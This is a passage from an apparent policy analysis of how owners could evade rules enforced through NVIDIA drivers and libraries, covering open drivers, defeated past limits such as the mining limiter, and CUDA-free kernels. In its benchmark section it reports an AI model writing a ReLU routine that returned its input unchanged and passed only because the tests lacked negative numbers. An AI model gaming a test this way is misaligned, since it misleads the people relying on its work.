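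There are three reasons to be cautious about this result. First, the guide's list also leaves out Fermi, the generation between Tesla and Kepler, which had no such signature requirement, so clock control was difficult even without one. Second, Nouveau's developers worked under constraints that a smuggler or a well-funded buyer of AI chips would ignore. They wanted code that Linux could legally distribute, and a participant in the same forum discussion complained that they refused help from hobbyists who had found ways around NVIDIA's signature checks on a games console. Third, GTX 900 cards still worked under Nouveau, but slowly, because the signature requirement blocked only the functions that the signed firmware controlled. A penalty based on clock speed would therefore slow an evader's calculations without stopping them.

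The GSP firmware also changed how independent drivers worked. Paul (2024) explained in *Future of nouveau/nova's display driver, and rvkms introduction!* that Nouveau now controlled the hardware through the GSP, whereas it had previously written to many of the hardware's registers directly. Its developers gained clock speeds they had wanted for years, but they came to depend on a large piece of code that they could not read in source form or change. If NVIDIA had put a speed cap in that firmware, it would have applied to Nouveau's users too.

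### Drivers written around the GSP

Nouveau now had to contain two rather different drivers, one for GPUs with a GSP and one for those without. Paul and others at Red Hat decided that writing a new driver would be simpler. Krummrich (2024) announced it in March 2024 in *Nova and staging Rust abstractions*. The new kernel driver, Nova, would be written in the programming language Rust, work only through the GSP, and eventually replace Nouveau on GPUs that have one.

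Nova has grown slowly. According to slides from the Linux Plumbers Conference, a meeting of kernel developers, it had 286 lines of code in Linux 6.15, from May 2025, and 6,872 in the first test version of Linux 6.19. At that point the driver could start the GSP on Ampere and Ada GPUs but could not yet handle computation or graphics. The Linux kernel documentation's *nova NVIDIA GPU drivers* (2026) describes the project as two drivers, a core driver that deals with the GPU and its firmware and a second built on top of it. As late as 30 April 2026, *drm: nova: demonstrate interaction with nova-core* (Courbot, 2026) had the second driver get the GPU's chipset name from the core driver and print it, purely as a demonstration.

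Red Hat started Nova, but NVIDIA engineers now write a good deal of it. One of them, Tabi (2026), in *gpu: nova-core: add Turing support*, added code for starting the GSP on Turing GPUs, including code to find the part of the firmware file that holds Turing's signatures. For Linux 7.3, Nova's developers improved support for Hopper and Blackwell and began to support virtual GPUs, which let several virtual machines share one chip. Ježek, in *Ovladač Nvidia Nova s novinkami pro jádro Linux 7.3*, adds that many people at NVIDIA were by then working on the driver. According to Maldonado's *NVIDIA sube su vGPU a Nova* (2026), part of the virtual GPU support is due in Linux 7.5 and the rest no earlier than 7.6. Nouveau remains the more practical in-kernel driver and already supports Hopper and Blackwell through the GSP, according to PenguinPulse's *Nova Open-Source Driver Nears Hopper/Blackwell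 GPU Enablement* (2026).

Nouveau and Nova replace NVIDIA's kernel module, but a program also needs a user-mode driver, and NVIDIA's CUDA does not run on Nouveau. NVK, which Faith Ekstrand of the software company Collabora began in 2022 with Herbst and Dave Airlie of Red Hat, fills part of this gap. It supports Vulkan, an open programming interface for graphics that can also run general calculations. Language-model software with a Vulkan version, such as llama.cpp, can run on NVK without any of NVIDIA's closed host software. NVK does not load firmware and relies on the kernel driver to start the GPU.

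The developers of tinygrad, a small AI framework from George Hotz's company tiny corp, wrote their own replacement for CUDA's user-mode driver in 2024. It sends its requests to NVIDIA's kernel module. In 2025 they added a driver that runs as an ordinary program and controls the GPU without that module. This driver runs only tinygrad's own programs, but for those it replaces all of NVIDIA's software on the host's processor. It still has the GPU load NVIDIA's signed GSP firmware.

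The most recent project, nvdriver, keeps CUDA and replaces the kernel module underneath it. Eric Hartford's organisation QuixiAI published version 0.1 on 29 November 2026 and version 0.2 two days later. The developers wrote it mainly in Rust and used AI to help with the reverse engineering. They want to remove limits that NVIDIA sets in software. Existing CUDA programs should run on it unmodified, according to Linuxiac's *Unofficial NVIDIA Linux Kernel Driver Emerges with CUDA Support* (2026).

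So far the evidence for that is strong on only one GPU. The project's documentation lists every generation from Maxwell to Rubin, but InsiderLLM's *nvdriver Unlocks What NVIDIA Kept From You?* found that the developers had verified only the Tesla V100 on real hardware. For the other families, they had compared their code with NVIDIA's in an emulator. The V100 is a Volta chip and has no GSP, so it avoids the firmware start-up that failed for early testers on one Turing card and one Ada card. A day later, *nvdriver* (Langner, 2026) reported short successful CUDA tests on an RTX 3090, an RTX 4060 and a laptop GPU, so these results may soon be out of date.

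On the V100, llama.cpp generated text about 3.5% more slowly with nvdriver than with NVIDIA's module. One would expect a small difference, since ordinary launches bypass the kernel module. An owner who switched modules to escape a rule might therefore lose very little speed.

| Driver | Developers | Replaces | What it could run in 2026 | NVIDIA's signed firmware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nouveau | Volunteers and Red Hat | Kernel module | Graphics and Vulkan programs, with a suitable user-mode driver | Optional on RTX 20 and 30 cards, needed on later ones |
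| NVK | Collabora and Red Hat | User-mode driver | Vulkan programs | Loaded by the kernel driver |
| Nova | Red Hat and NVIDIA | Kernel module | No ordinary programs as of April | Needed |
| tinygrad's drivers | tiny corp | User-mode driver and, since 2025, the kernel module | tinygrad's AI programs | Needed |
| nvdriver | QuixiAI | Kernel module | CUDA programs, with thorough tests only on the V100 | Needed |

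None of these projects has written replacement firmware for a GPU with a GSP, but several versions of the host software now exist. Nouveau took volunteers many years, whereas nvdriver's developers had AI tools and could build on NVIDIA's closed libraries and firmware. If AI continues to make reverse engineering easier, keeping the kernel module's source closed would protect a rule even less than it did before 2022.

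But a signature on the firmware doesn't by itself control who uses it. The GPU verifies that NVIDIA signed the GSP's code, but not that requests come from NVIDIA's kernel module. If it did, Nouveau and tinygrad's driver could not work. In an older example, Langner reports that nvdriver, which takes its firmware from NVIDIA's own driver package, runs the V100's memory at 1,107 MHz instead of the usual 877.5 MHz, even though Nouveau never got usable clock control on the V100's generation, Volta. One user reported crashes and useless results at the higher speed. To make a limit hold under every driver, NVIDIA would have to put it in the firmware or the silicon and have the chip refuse any request that exceeded it.

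## What happened to limits that vendors put in drivers

For years NVIDIA has used its drivers to stop customers from doing certain things with GPUs they own. It did this for commercial reasons, usually to keep cheap gaming cards from competing with expensive professional ones. But each limit was a rule about what a chip could do, and most are old enough that we know how they turned out. The most elaborate one restricted cryptocurrency mining.

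### The mining limiter

Until September 2022, people could earn money on the Ethereum network by mining, which meant having GPUs repeat one calculation as fast as possible. In early 2021 this was so profitable that miners were buying up gaming cards, and gamers struggled to find any. On 18 February, *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (Wuebbling, 2021) announced that the drivers for NVIDIA's next card, the GeForce RTX 3060, would detect specific attributes of Ethereum's algorithm and cut the hash rate, the number of calculations per second, by about half. Miners could instead buy a new line of NVIDIA cards made only for mining.

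NVIDIA first said that "the software cannot be hacked to remove the limiter", according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia says its cryptocurrency mining limiter 'cannot be hacked'*. It then said, more carefully, that end users could not remove the limiter from the driver because of a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the card's BIOS (its start-up firmware). This design was a commercial example of a chip that works only with a signed driver.

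The RTX 3060 went on sale on 25 February, and its mining limiter failed in less than three weeks. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*, reported on 16 March that driver 470.05, a test version for developers and Windows testers, lacked part of the limiter's code. NVIDIA confirmed that it had included internal development code by accident, and withdrew the driver. By then many people had copies, which had no expiry date and which the cards accepted because they carried NVIDIA's genuine signature.

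The damage was limited at first because the driver ran only on Windows, while industrial miners preferred Linux, and because some of its other checks for mining still worked. But Smith estimated that an unrestricted RTX 3060 could earn about $5 a day, enough to repay its $329 list price in just over two months.

NVIDIA responded by changing the cards. From mid-May, newly shipped RTX 3060s would require driver 466.27 or later. Despite its lower number, 466.27 was newer than 470.05. NVIDIA did not explain how the cards would refuse older drivers. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle*, guessed that NVIDIA had set one or more eFuses, on-chip bits that cannot be reset, so that the chip would reject older BIOS versions and the new BIOS would reject older drivers. The revised cards had the same name and packaging as the old ones. People who already owned an RTX 3060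 could keep using the faulty driver.

Later in May, NVIDIA extended the limiter to newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards, which it labelled "Lite Hash Rate". Wuebbling said in *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers* that the change did not affect cards people had already bought. *NVIDIA To Extend Ethereum Throttle to GeForce RTX 3080* (Smith, 2021) reported that the new cards, too, had a BIOS that required a minimum driver version. NVIDIA exempted the RTX 3090, whose $1,500 price made it less popular with miners. Smith thought the company also wanted to avoid a flood of second-hand gaming cards when the mining boom ended, as had happened in 2018.

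This version held for a little under three months. In mid-August 2021, an update to NBMiner, a mining program, raised the hash rate from 50% of normal to between 68% and 70%, according to TechPowerUp's *NBMiner Update Restores up to 70% Mining Performance of NVIDIA LHR GPUs* (2021). Liu's *NBMiner Partially Cracks Nvidia Anti-Mining Limiter* calculated that this gave an RTX 3060 Ti up to 41 million hashes per second (MH/s) instead of about 30. NBMiner worked with NVIDIA's latest drivers on both Windows and Linux, so requiring a minimum driver version would not have stopped it. The limiter had to recognise mining from how a program used the GPU, which the mining software's developers controlled.

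Nine months later, NiceHash, a mining software company, announced a complete unlock for some cards, as The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround* (2022) reported on 8 May. The website Benchmark.pl tested it on an RTX 3080 Ti and got 117 MH/s, compared with 85–88 MH/s with earlier software, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked*. A few owners of other cards saw no improvement. NVIDIA had put a third version of the limiter in two models released that year, and within weeks NiceHash had restored 90% of their speed too, according to Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB*.

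NVIDIA responded the same month with driver 512.95, which restored the limit. An RTX 3060's mining speed fell from 46 to 25 MH/s, according to Guru3D's *NVIDIA Re-Enables LHR On Its Graphics Cards With New Driver*. But the cards still accepted the previous driver, 512.77. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Latest Driver Update Tackles Cryptomining Crack* predicted that committed miners would keep using it, and that the change would affect casual miners more because they also played games and would eventually want the new driver's improvements.

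On 15 September 2022, Ethereum switched to a system that needs no mining. The following month, NVIDIA removed the limiter in driver 522.25 without mentioning it in the release notes, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022). PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* (2022) confirmed the removal with a test on a related currency, in which an RTX 3080 Ti's hash rate rose from 75 MH/s to over 103 MH/s.

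The limiter did have some effect. A miner who bought a Lite Hash Rate card in late May 2021 and always ran the best software available would have mined at half speed for about 80 days, at roughly 69% of full speed for 265 days, and at full speed for the last 131 days before Ethereum's switch. In total, the miner would have lost about a quarter of the card's possible output. NVIDIA wanted to make its cards less attractive to miners during a boom, and a temporary penalty partly achieves that, but an export condition has to last for as long as the chip is worth using.

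The test driver of March 2021 is probably the most important case for anyone designing a chip rule. A signature proves that NVIDIA made a driver, but NVIDIA also makes drivers without limits for its own testing. If a chip accepts every driver its maker has signed, the least restrictive one sets the real limit. The same thing happened on a smaller scale in May 2022, when miners kept using driver 512.77. Rollback protection is the remedy, but it has to be in place before the first sale. NVIDIA could build it into the revised RTX 3060, but owners of earlier cards had no reason to install it.

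### Four other limits on gaming cards

For several years, NVIDIA's Windows driver for GeForce gaming cards would not start if it detected that it was running in a virtual machine. NVIDIA sold professional cards for that use. Hobbyists who wanted to play Windows games on Linux computers found ways around the check and shared them. NVIDIA dropped the restriction in March 2021, when its release 465 drivers officially allowed owners to assign a whole GeForce card to a Windows virtual machine.

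NVIDIA kept a stricter limit on sharing one GPU among several virtual machines, a feature it sells as licensed software for professional and data-centre cards. Many of its gaming cards use the same chips as those cards. In April 2021 a developer published a tool that made the feature work on gaming cards up to the Turing generation, where only the host software enforced the limit. The tool did not work on gaming cards of the next generation, Ampere, where sharing also depends on a hardware feature that NVIDIA enables only on certain professional and data-centre models.

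NVIDIA's gaming cards also have circuits for compressing video, and the driver caps how many videos they can compress at the same time. The cap was two for years, while many professional cards had none. By the late 2010s, owners were circulating modified drivers without the cap and updating them as NVIDIA published new releases. NVIDIA raised the cap to three in 2020, five in 2023 and eight in 2024, but didn't say that the modified drivers were the reason.

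The limit most relevant to AI is on direct transfer between GPUs, also called peer-to-peer. When several GPUs work on one model, they constantly exchange data. Direct transfer lets one GPU read another's memory without first copying the data through the host's memory. In late 2022, an owner of two RTX 4090 cards reported that NVIDIA's own test of this feature failed. Puget Systems, a computer maker, then found that programs using the feature crashed or produced corrupted results, according to Tom's Hardware. Months after the first report, NVIDIA replied that the RTX 4090 did not support direct transfer and that future drivers would stop reporting that it did.

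The card's hardware was capable of direct transfer, however. *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) describes the feature as "soft locked" by NVIDIA's drivers. In 2024, less than two years after the card's launch, tiny corp published a modified version of NVIDIA's open kernel module that enabled it. NVIDIA did not change its policy. In the NVIDIA developer forum thread *P2P issue using two RTX 5090 GPUs*, a company representative said that the newer RTX 50 series did not support direct transfer either and pointed the user to professional and data-centre cards.

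The restriction on the RTX 5090 also seems to have been in the driver. A user of vLLM, a program for running language models, reported in the forum post *Dual RTX 5090 TP=2* that a modified version of the open kernel module enabled direct transfer between two of these cards. The average speed gain across nine settings was only 2.7%, and in one setting the cards were slower with direct transfer on. The user ran each test only once. Training on many cards involves more communication than running a model on two, so the gain in training could be larger.

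### A limit by contract alone

Around the end of 2017, NVIDIA added a clause to the licence for its GeForce drivers that forbids their use in data centres, except for blockchain processing. No code enforces the clause, and the card cannot detect whether it is in a data centre. The clause applies to the driver because NVIDIA does not have the same control over a card it has sold. NVIDIA has published the kernel module under an open licence, but the clause still binds owners who use CUDA, because CUDA needs the closed user-mode driver. NVIDIA has similarly used licence terms against software that translates CUDA programs for other chips.

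A contract restrains companies that can be sued or that depend on NVIDIA for their next delivery. Large cloud companies fit both descriptions, so they have good reason to rent out data-centre GPUs rather than consumer cards. The clause has much less force over other organisations. Gupta and colleagues cite reporting that organisations in China use RTX 3090 and 4090 cards for AI. *Puro-2B* (Luo, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team from Tsinghua University and Pengcheng Laboratory used 24 RTX 5090 cards, and later 96, to train a language model with two billion parameters from scratch. The computing cost less than $6,900, and the model performed almost as well as Qwen2.5-1.5B, which Alibaba released in 2024. The model is small by current standards, but whether or not the clause covered that cluster, it did not prevent the training.

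### Limits in silicon, and the chips made for China

No modified driver has given gaming cards features that their hardware doesn't support. The chip in the RTX 3090 has only two units for double-precision arithmetic (calculations with 64-bit numbers) in each multiprocessor, so it runs this arithmetic at 1/64 of its single-precision speed. The RTX 4090 and 5090 have no NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs. Owners could unlock direct transfers between these cards, but the data still travels over the slower PCIe connection to the motherboard.

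Disabling circuits on a chip is less secure than leaving them out. In late 2010, owners of AMD's Radeon HD 6950 found that they could restore processing units that AMD had disabled, because the setting was in firmware they could replace. A vendor can prevent this by disabling the units with fuses, or by putting the setting in firmware that the chip checks.

The A800 and H800 are the most important examples of deliberately limited AI chips. The American export rules of October 2022 applied to chips that had both high computing performance and the ability to transfer data to other chips at 600 GB/s or more. NVIDIA therefore sold the A800 in China, a version of the A100 with its NVLink rate cut from 600 to 400 GB/s, and later the H800, a version of the H100 cut from 900 to 400 GB/s.

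NVIDIA told Reuters in November 2022 that nobody could program the A800 to exceed the limit. If that is right, the limit was not an ordinary driver setting, but the statement gives no details of how it was enforced. An A100 has twelve NVLink connections of 50 GB/s each and an H100 has eighteen, so either chip would match the 400 GB/s limit with eight of them working. NVIDIA may have disabled the rest, which either fuses or signed firmware could do.

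Gupta and colleagues list several ways in which Chinese companies obtained restricted computing power, including stockpiling, smuggling and renting, but they don't list restoring the A800's or H800's bandwidth. This is weak evidence that the limit held, since a company that had restored the bandwidth would have had good reason to keep it secret. Sales of the two chips ended because the US government changed its rules in October 2023, replacing the transfer-rate threshold with measures of computing performance that covered both.

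NVIDIA has also made gaming cards to fit the export rules. The RTX 5090 D, which went on sale in China in January 2025, has about 29% less AI performance than the RTX 5090 by NVIDIA's published specifications (2,375 trillion operations a second, down from 3,352). Before the launch, Tom's Hardware's *China-tailored RTX 5090D has AI and cryptomining limiters* relayed a single forum user's claim that the card locked itself after about three seconds of certain work and would not run alongside a second card. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cuts down the China-specific RTX 5090D AI TOPS performance* says NVIDIA was unlikely to have disabled whole-number formats in the hardware, but NVIDIA had not explained the limit. Jon Peddie Research reports that NVIDIA locked AI performance in firmware and reduced the memory on a later version, the RTX 5090 D v2, which China then banned.

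| Limit | Where it was | How long it held | What ended it | NVIDIA's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum mining | Driver, with checks in BIOS and chip | Under three weeks on the first cards; on revised ones, three months until a partial defeat and a year until a full one | NVIDIA's own test driver, then mining programs | Minimum driver versions on new cards; removed the limit in October 2022 |
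| Gaming cards in virtual machines | Driver | Several years, with known workarounds | NVIDIA's decision in March 2021 | Official support |
| Sharing a gaming card among virtual machines | Host software; hardware too from Ampere on | Until April 2021 on cards up to Turing | A published tool | Kept the limit |
| Simultaneous video compression | Driver | Until the late 2010s | Modified drivers | Raised the cap from two to eight by 2024 |
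| Direct transfer on the RTX 4090 | Driver | Less than two years | A modified kernel module | Kept the limit on the RTX 50 series |
| Gaming cards in data centres | Licence only | No technical limit to defeat | Still a licence term | Relies on contract |
| A800 and H800 transfer rate | Below the driver, by NVIDIA's account | No reported defeat in the sources here | New export rules stopped sales in October 2023 | Made other chips for China, such as the H20 |

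### Why these cases may mislead

The table can't be used to estimate what share of driver limits fail, because a tool that removes a limit gets headlines and thousands of users, which makes failures much easier to find than limits nobody attacked. The table does show that owners can defeat such limits on several generations of hardware, even when the vendor has tied the driver to the chip, as it did with the mining limit.

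The dates when these limits ended are also a poor measure of their technical strength. NVIDIA removed the mining limiter once it no longer served a purpose, and chose to let gaming cards work in virtual machines. It might have defended either limit for longer if a government had required it to.

Most of these limits protected cheap features on cards that cost a few hundred or a few thousand dollars, so it isn't clear whether limits on AI chips would be easier or harder to break. NVIDIA had little reason to spend heavily on defending them, and would presumably work harder on a rule that its export licences depended on. But the attackers were hobbyists and small companies, with far less to gain than a buyer of thousands of data-centre chips.

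The mining limiter also had to recognise one kind of program, which is harder than what some chip rules would require. Ethereum mining was unusually easy to recognise. Smith describes it as almost entirely random reads from memory, unlike games and most other computing, and never saw the limiter slow anything else on the RTX 3060. Miners still got past the limiter. A usage licence that stops all work when it expires doesn't have to recognise anything, so NBMiner's success is little evidence that such a licence could be bypassed. A rule that forbids training but allows other uses of the same chip would require recognising training, which is harder than recognising Ethereum mining.

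The people who defeated these limits risked little more than a voided warranty or a licence dispute, and no export penalties applied to them. NiceHash announced its unlock on Twitter, and tiny corp published its code under its own name. The threat of prosecution would probably keep most such companies from publishing a way around an export condition, which would slow the spread of any method they found. It would deter smugglers less, because they have no need to publish anything.

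## Software that does without CUDA

The simplest way to avoid a rule in NVIDIA's software is not to run the part that contains it. How practical that is depends on how much of the software a developer can do without, how much slower the replacement is, and how much work it requires.

Developers avoid CUDA in several ways. Many stop calling NVIDIA's compute libraries but keep its chips and driver. A few also replace the driver, with projects such as tinygrad's. Others move their work to chips from AMD, Huawei or Google. Moving to another maker's chips does not remove a rule from an NVIDIA chip, so good software for AMD's chips is not evidence that rules on NVIDIA's chips are easy to escape.

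### Writing GPU routines without NVIDIA's libraries

Triton, OpenAI's open-source language and compiler, is one of the most popular ways to write GPU routines without NVIDIA's libraries. (Such routines are called kernels, but they are unrelated to an operating system's kernel.) The programmer describes operations on whole blocks of a matrix in a form of Python, and the compiler works out how to divide each block among the GPU's threads and when to move data.

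*Xe-Forge* (2026) describes Triton's compilation stages. Triton first translates the Python code into its own intermediate code, which still operates on blocks of data. It then optimises this code, for example by arranging memory reads so that neighbouring threads read neighbouring addresses. It converts the result into the intermediate code of LLVM, a widely used set of open-source compiler tools, and then, for an NVIDIA GPU, into PTX. NVIDIA's assembler, ptxas, turns the PTX into machine instructions. Users can save every version of the code to a file, as an example from PyTorch shows.

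A Triton routine therefore needs ptxas and the user-mode driver, which loads and launches it. It doesn't need cuBLAS or cuDNN (NVIDIA's library of neural-network operations). If NVIDIA put the meter with a limit of 10²¹ operations into both libraries, an owner who wrote the matrix multiplications in Triton could train a model for months without the meter counting any of those multiplications.

Moving the meter into ptxas wouldn't help much. ptxas assembles a routine once, but the GPU may then run it billions of times, and the owner could keep an old copy of ptxas anyway. NVIDIA could in principle make its chips run only routines it had signed, as they already do with firmware. But Triton compiles routines on the user's own machine in a few seconds, and requiring NVIDIA to approve each one before it could run would make the chips nearly useless for AI research.

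A meter in cuBLAS would also miss work by people who are not trying to evade it. PyTorch's compiler mainly uses Triton when it combines several operations into one routine, and vLLM relies on handwritten Triton routines for operations such as attention, according to *Xe-Forge*. *Triton for MTIA* (2026) calls Triton the de facto language for this kind of optimisation. A regulator who saw a suspiciously low count could not tell whether the user was evading the meter or just using PyTorch in the ordinary way.

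The Chinese AI company DeepSeek has stopped using cuBLAS for matrix multiplication in its main model. Its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), explains that cuBLAS could not provide batch invariance, a guarantee that the model's output for a piece of text is bit-for-bit identical regardless of what other text the GPU processes alongside it. DeepSeek replaced cuBLAS "end-to-end" with its own open-source library, DeepGEMM. To do this, its engineers had to give up a common technique for speeding up small batches, but they report that DeepGEMM performs as well or better without it in most major scenarios.

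For most other operations, DeepSeek used TileLang, an open-source language that also works on blocks but lets the programmer control where data is stored in GPU memory. The model's design would have required hundreds of separate PyTorch operations, and TileLang routines replaced the vast majority of them in both large-scale training and the finished service.

DeepGEMM also uses PTX instructions specific to Hopper GPUs (Costa, Castes and colleagues, *AI as a Compiler*, 2026). Hand-written PTX still depends on CUDA, because PTX belongs to NVIDIA and the code still goes through ptxas and the driver. But it lets developers use a chip's newest features without waiting for NVIDIA to add them to a library.

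One of DeepSeek's routines, MegaMoE, would be hard to measure even with a meter in the driver. DeepSeek-V4 is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each piece of text to a few of its many sub-networks, often on other GPUs. A layer has to send the data out, carry out two rounds of matrix multiplication and collect the results, and MegaMoE does all of this in a single routine. *DeepSeek-V4* reports a speed-up of 1.50 to 1.73 times over strong versions that run the steps separately, for general use of the model. A meter in cuBLAS would record no calls, and a meter in the driver would record one launch but not how many multiplications it contained.

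DeepSeek did all this for engineering reasons, with no chip rule to escape, and then published DeepGEMM. A chip owner who wanted to avoid a meter in cuBLAS could download DeepGEMM and use it instead.

Triton, TileLang and DeepGEMM all launch their work through the user-mode driver, so a rule there would at least apply to them. Replacing that driver is harder, because independent versions run only certain kinds of program. An owner would probably do better to modify NVIDIA's driver, as others have done to remove its cap on video compression.

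### The cost in speed

Matrix multiplication is the hardest operation to move off CUDA without losing speed, because NVIDIA has spent years tuning its cuBLAS library for it. *AutoKernel* (2026) reports that Triton routinely reaches 80% to 95% of cuBLAS's throughput. An owner who gave up cuBLAS would therefore need about 5% to 25% more chips to do the same multiplications in the same time, which is a small loss compared with having a licence stop the chips.

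Other operations can lose less performance or even gain some. In *TileLang* (2025), the language's developers reported performance comparable to specialised vendor libraries, and sometimes better, on both NVIDIA and AMD GPUs. *TileBench* (2026) compared Triton with cuTile, a similar language from NVIDIA, on a range of AI operations. Both were substantially faster than PyTorch. Triton was the faster of the two overall, though cuTile was competitive on a few workloads that suit NVIDIA's matrix units.

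Triton routines often need hand tuning for a particular workload and do not run equally well on every GPU, according to *The Anatomy of a Triton Attention Kernel* (2025), although software can search for good settings automatically. NVIDIA doesn't seem to object to developers using Triton. It is building a new way to compile Triton programs with its own compiler technology, described in *Advancing GPU Programming with the CUDA Tile IR Backend for OpenAI Triton*.

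### Routines written by AI

Writing a fast GPU routine used to require a specialist, and such specialists are scarce. If AI models can write these routines, replacing a library becomes much cheaper.

*KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu et al., 2026) tested seven models on 250 programming tasks, from single operations to whole neural networks, using NVIDIA's H200. Each model had five independent attempts at each task, without feedback, and its fastest correct routine counted. The best model, GPT-5.5, solved 96% to 99% of the tasks at each level of difficulty, but its routines ran on average at only 0.88 times the speed of PyTorch, which calls cuBLAS for matrix multiplication.

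Under the benchmark's usual scoring, GPT-5.5's routines had seemed to run 1.43 times as fast as PyTorch's. The difference arises mainly because the usual scoring runs PyTorch without TF32, a setting that speeds up 32-bit matrix multiplication on recent NVIDIA chips. Some routines also scored well only because of flaws in the tests. For ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, GPT-5.5 wrote a routine that returned its input unchanged. The routine passed because the test inputs contained no negative numbers, and its apparent speed-up was 374 times.

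*CuTeGen* (2026) reports a much better average, 1.71 times the speed of PyTorch over 209 tasks, for an AI agent that writes and then optimises routines. But on single operations that PyTorch passes straight to cuBLAS or cuDNN, most AI-written routines are slower than the library, which runs at or near the hardware's peak. Using NVIDIA's version wherever it is faster raises CuTeGen's average to 2.16 times, but this option isn't available to someone avoiding a rule built into NVIDIA's libraries.

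AI models are quickly getting better at writing low-level GPU code. Costa and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra translate Triton routines directly into PTX, then test, time and revise them. They gave several OpenAI models the same 16-bit matrix multiplication with the same budget. GPT-5.4 reached 0.73 times Triton's speed, GPT-5.5 reached 0.87, and GPT-6 Astra was the first to match it. Writing the code cost less than $1.50 in fees for simple operations and roughly $5 to $12 for convolution and matrix multiplication.

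| Test | Workload | NVIDIA chip | Speed | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AutoKernel* | Matrix multiplication in Triton | Not specified | 0.80–0.95 | cuBLAS |
| Zhang and colleagues | Benchmark tasks, written by GPT-5.5 | H200 | 0.88 | PyTorch, with TF32 on |
| *CuTeGen* | 209 benchmark tasks, written by an AI agent | Not specified | 1.71 | PyTorch |
| Costa and colleagues | 16-bit matrix multiplication, written by GPT-6 Astra | H100 | 0.83 | Triton |
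| Costa and colleagues | The same | L40S and B200 | About 1.0 | Triton |
| Costa and colleagues | 8-bit matrix multiplication, written by GPT-6 Astra | H100 | 1.61 | Triton |

The last three rows compare AI-written code with tuned Triton, so they don't show how that code would perform against cuBLAS. GPT-6 Astra also started from working Triton programs, which already specified what each routine should compute.

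Still, at $15 a routine, the AI fees for 300 routines would be only $4,500. That excludes GPU time and engineers' time to check the results, and checking is probably the larger expense. A slightly wrong routine can spoil a long training run without crashing. Costa and colleagues extended a tool that can prove routines correct if the arithmetic is treated as exact. It covered most of their common routines.

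### AMD's chips and translated CUDA programs

ROCm, AMD's counterpart to CUDA, is a collection of compilers, libraries and drivers for AMD's GPUs. Its programming language, HIP, resembles CUDA so closely that tools can convert much of a CUDA program's source code automatically.

ROCm shows that another company can write its own versions of NVIDIA's libraries and keep them good enough for large AI models. Doing so takes continuing effort. When DeepSeek-V4 came out in April 2026, ROCm ran it poorly for the first few days, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis, and AMD's engineers then greatly improved its performance within a month. NVIDIA's own software for running language models also had trouble with the new model. ROCm does not free an NVIDIA chip from a rule enforced in NVIDIA's software, because HIP programs compiled for NVIDIA's GPUs still run through CUDA.

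A government that wanted to enforce rules on AMD's chips would face the same weakness. AMD's kernel driver is part of Linux, so anyone can read, change and rebuild it, and most of ROCm is also open source. An owner could remove a meter from either at least as easily as from NVIDIA's published module. Like NVIDIA, AMD would have to put a binding rule in firmware that the chip verifies, or in silicon.

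Some developers want to run CUDA programs on other chips without converting the source code. Spectral Compute's SCALE compiles CUDA source code for AMD's GPUs. ZLUDA works with programs already compiled for NVIDIA's chips. Its developers describe it on the project page as a drop-in replacement for CUDA with "near-native performance".

ZLUDA has depended on one developer, Andrzej Janik, and on changing sponsors. Janik began it in 2020 for Intel's GPUs. AMD paid for a version for its own GPUs from about 2022, then withdrew in 2024 and made Janik rebuild the code it had funded. Another sponsor has since left, and ZLUDA is now a weekend project, according to Tom's Hardware's *CUDA emulator for AMD GPUs Zluda loses funding with v6 release*. It supports AMD's recent desktop GPUs but not its server ones. Support for NVIDIA GPUs is unlikely because their owners can already use CUDA, so ZLUDA would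 not help an owner trying to escape a rule on an NVIDIA data-centre chip.

NVIDIA uses the CUDA toolkit's licence to discourage translation. NVIDIA's *EULA* (2026) forbids users to reverse engineer the output of NVIDIA's tools to translate it for another maker's chips. It also limits use of the toolkit to developing applications for systems with NVIDIA GPUs. TechPowerUp (2024) reported that a software engineer drew attention to the translation clause in March 2024. Tom's Hardware found the clause in the licence text installed with CUDA 11.6 and later versions, and thought it was aimed at ZLUDA and some Chinese GPU makers. The clause does not seem to cover developers who convert their own source code to HIP.

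Another clause in the licence would matter more directly to a chip rule. It forbids users to bypass any security, digital rights management or authentication mechanism in the toolkit. That would probably cover removing a licence check from cuBLAS. It wouldn't cover using DeepGEMM instead, because neither this clause nor the ones on translation require anyone to use cuBLAS. NVIDIA can ask users for information to verify compliance and can end the licence of any user who breaks its terms. Like the data-centre clause, the bypass clause mostly restrains companies that depend on NVIDIA.

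### Huawei and the work of leaving NVIDIA

Huawei's software for its Ascend AI chips is called CANN. Chinese developers had relied almost exclusively on CUDA, according to EHangzhou's *DeepSeek unveils AI model for domestic chips* (2026), so Huawei had to make it easier to switch to Ascend. The torch_npu plug-in lets standard PyTorch code run on Ascend. The think tank Bruegel argues that this lowers the largest single cost of switching, since most AI developers write in PyTorch rather than directly in CUDA. Wccftech reports that a newer version of CANN adds a CUDA-like way of programming. In August 2026, Huawei presented an open-source version of Triton for Ascend, according to Open Source For You's *Huawei Open Sources AscendNPU IR And Triton-Ascend*.

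DeepSeek then did much of the remaining work. On 30 September 2026 it announced open-source programming tools for Ascend, developed with Huawei's support, including Ascend versions of TileLang and DeepGEMM (Reuters, *DeepSeek Partners With Huawei To Develop Chip Programming Tools*, 2026). According to *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026), Huawei supplies chips that DeepSeek needs, and in exchange DeepSeek supplies the models and engineering that make the chips useful. Shan and Patel expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's software by 2027 or 2028. DeepSeek reportedly plans to train its next large model, V5, mainly on Huawei's Ascend 950 (Li, *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, 2026).

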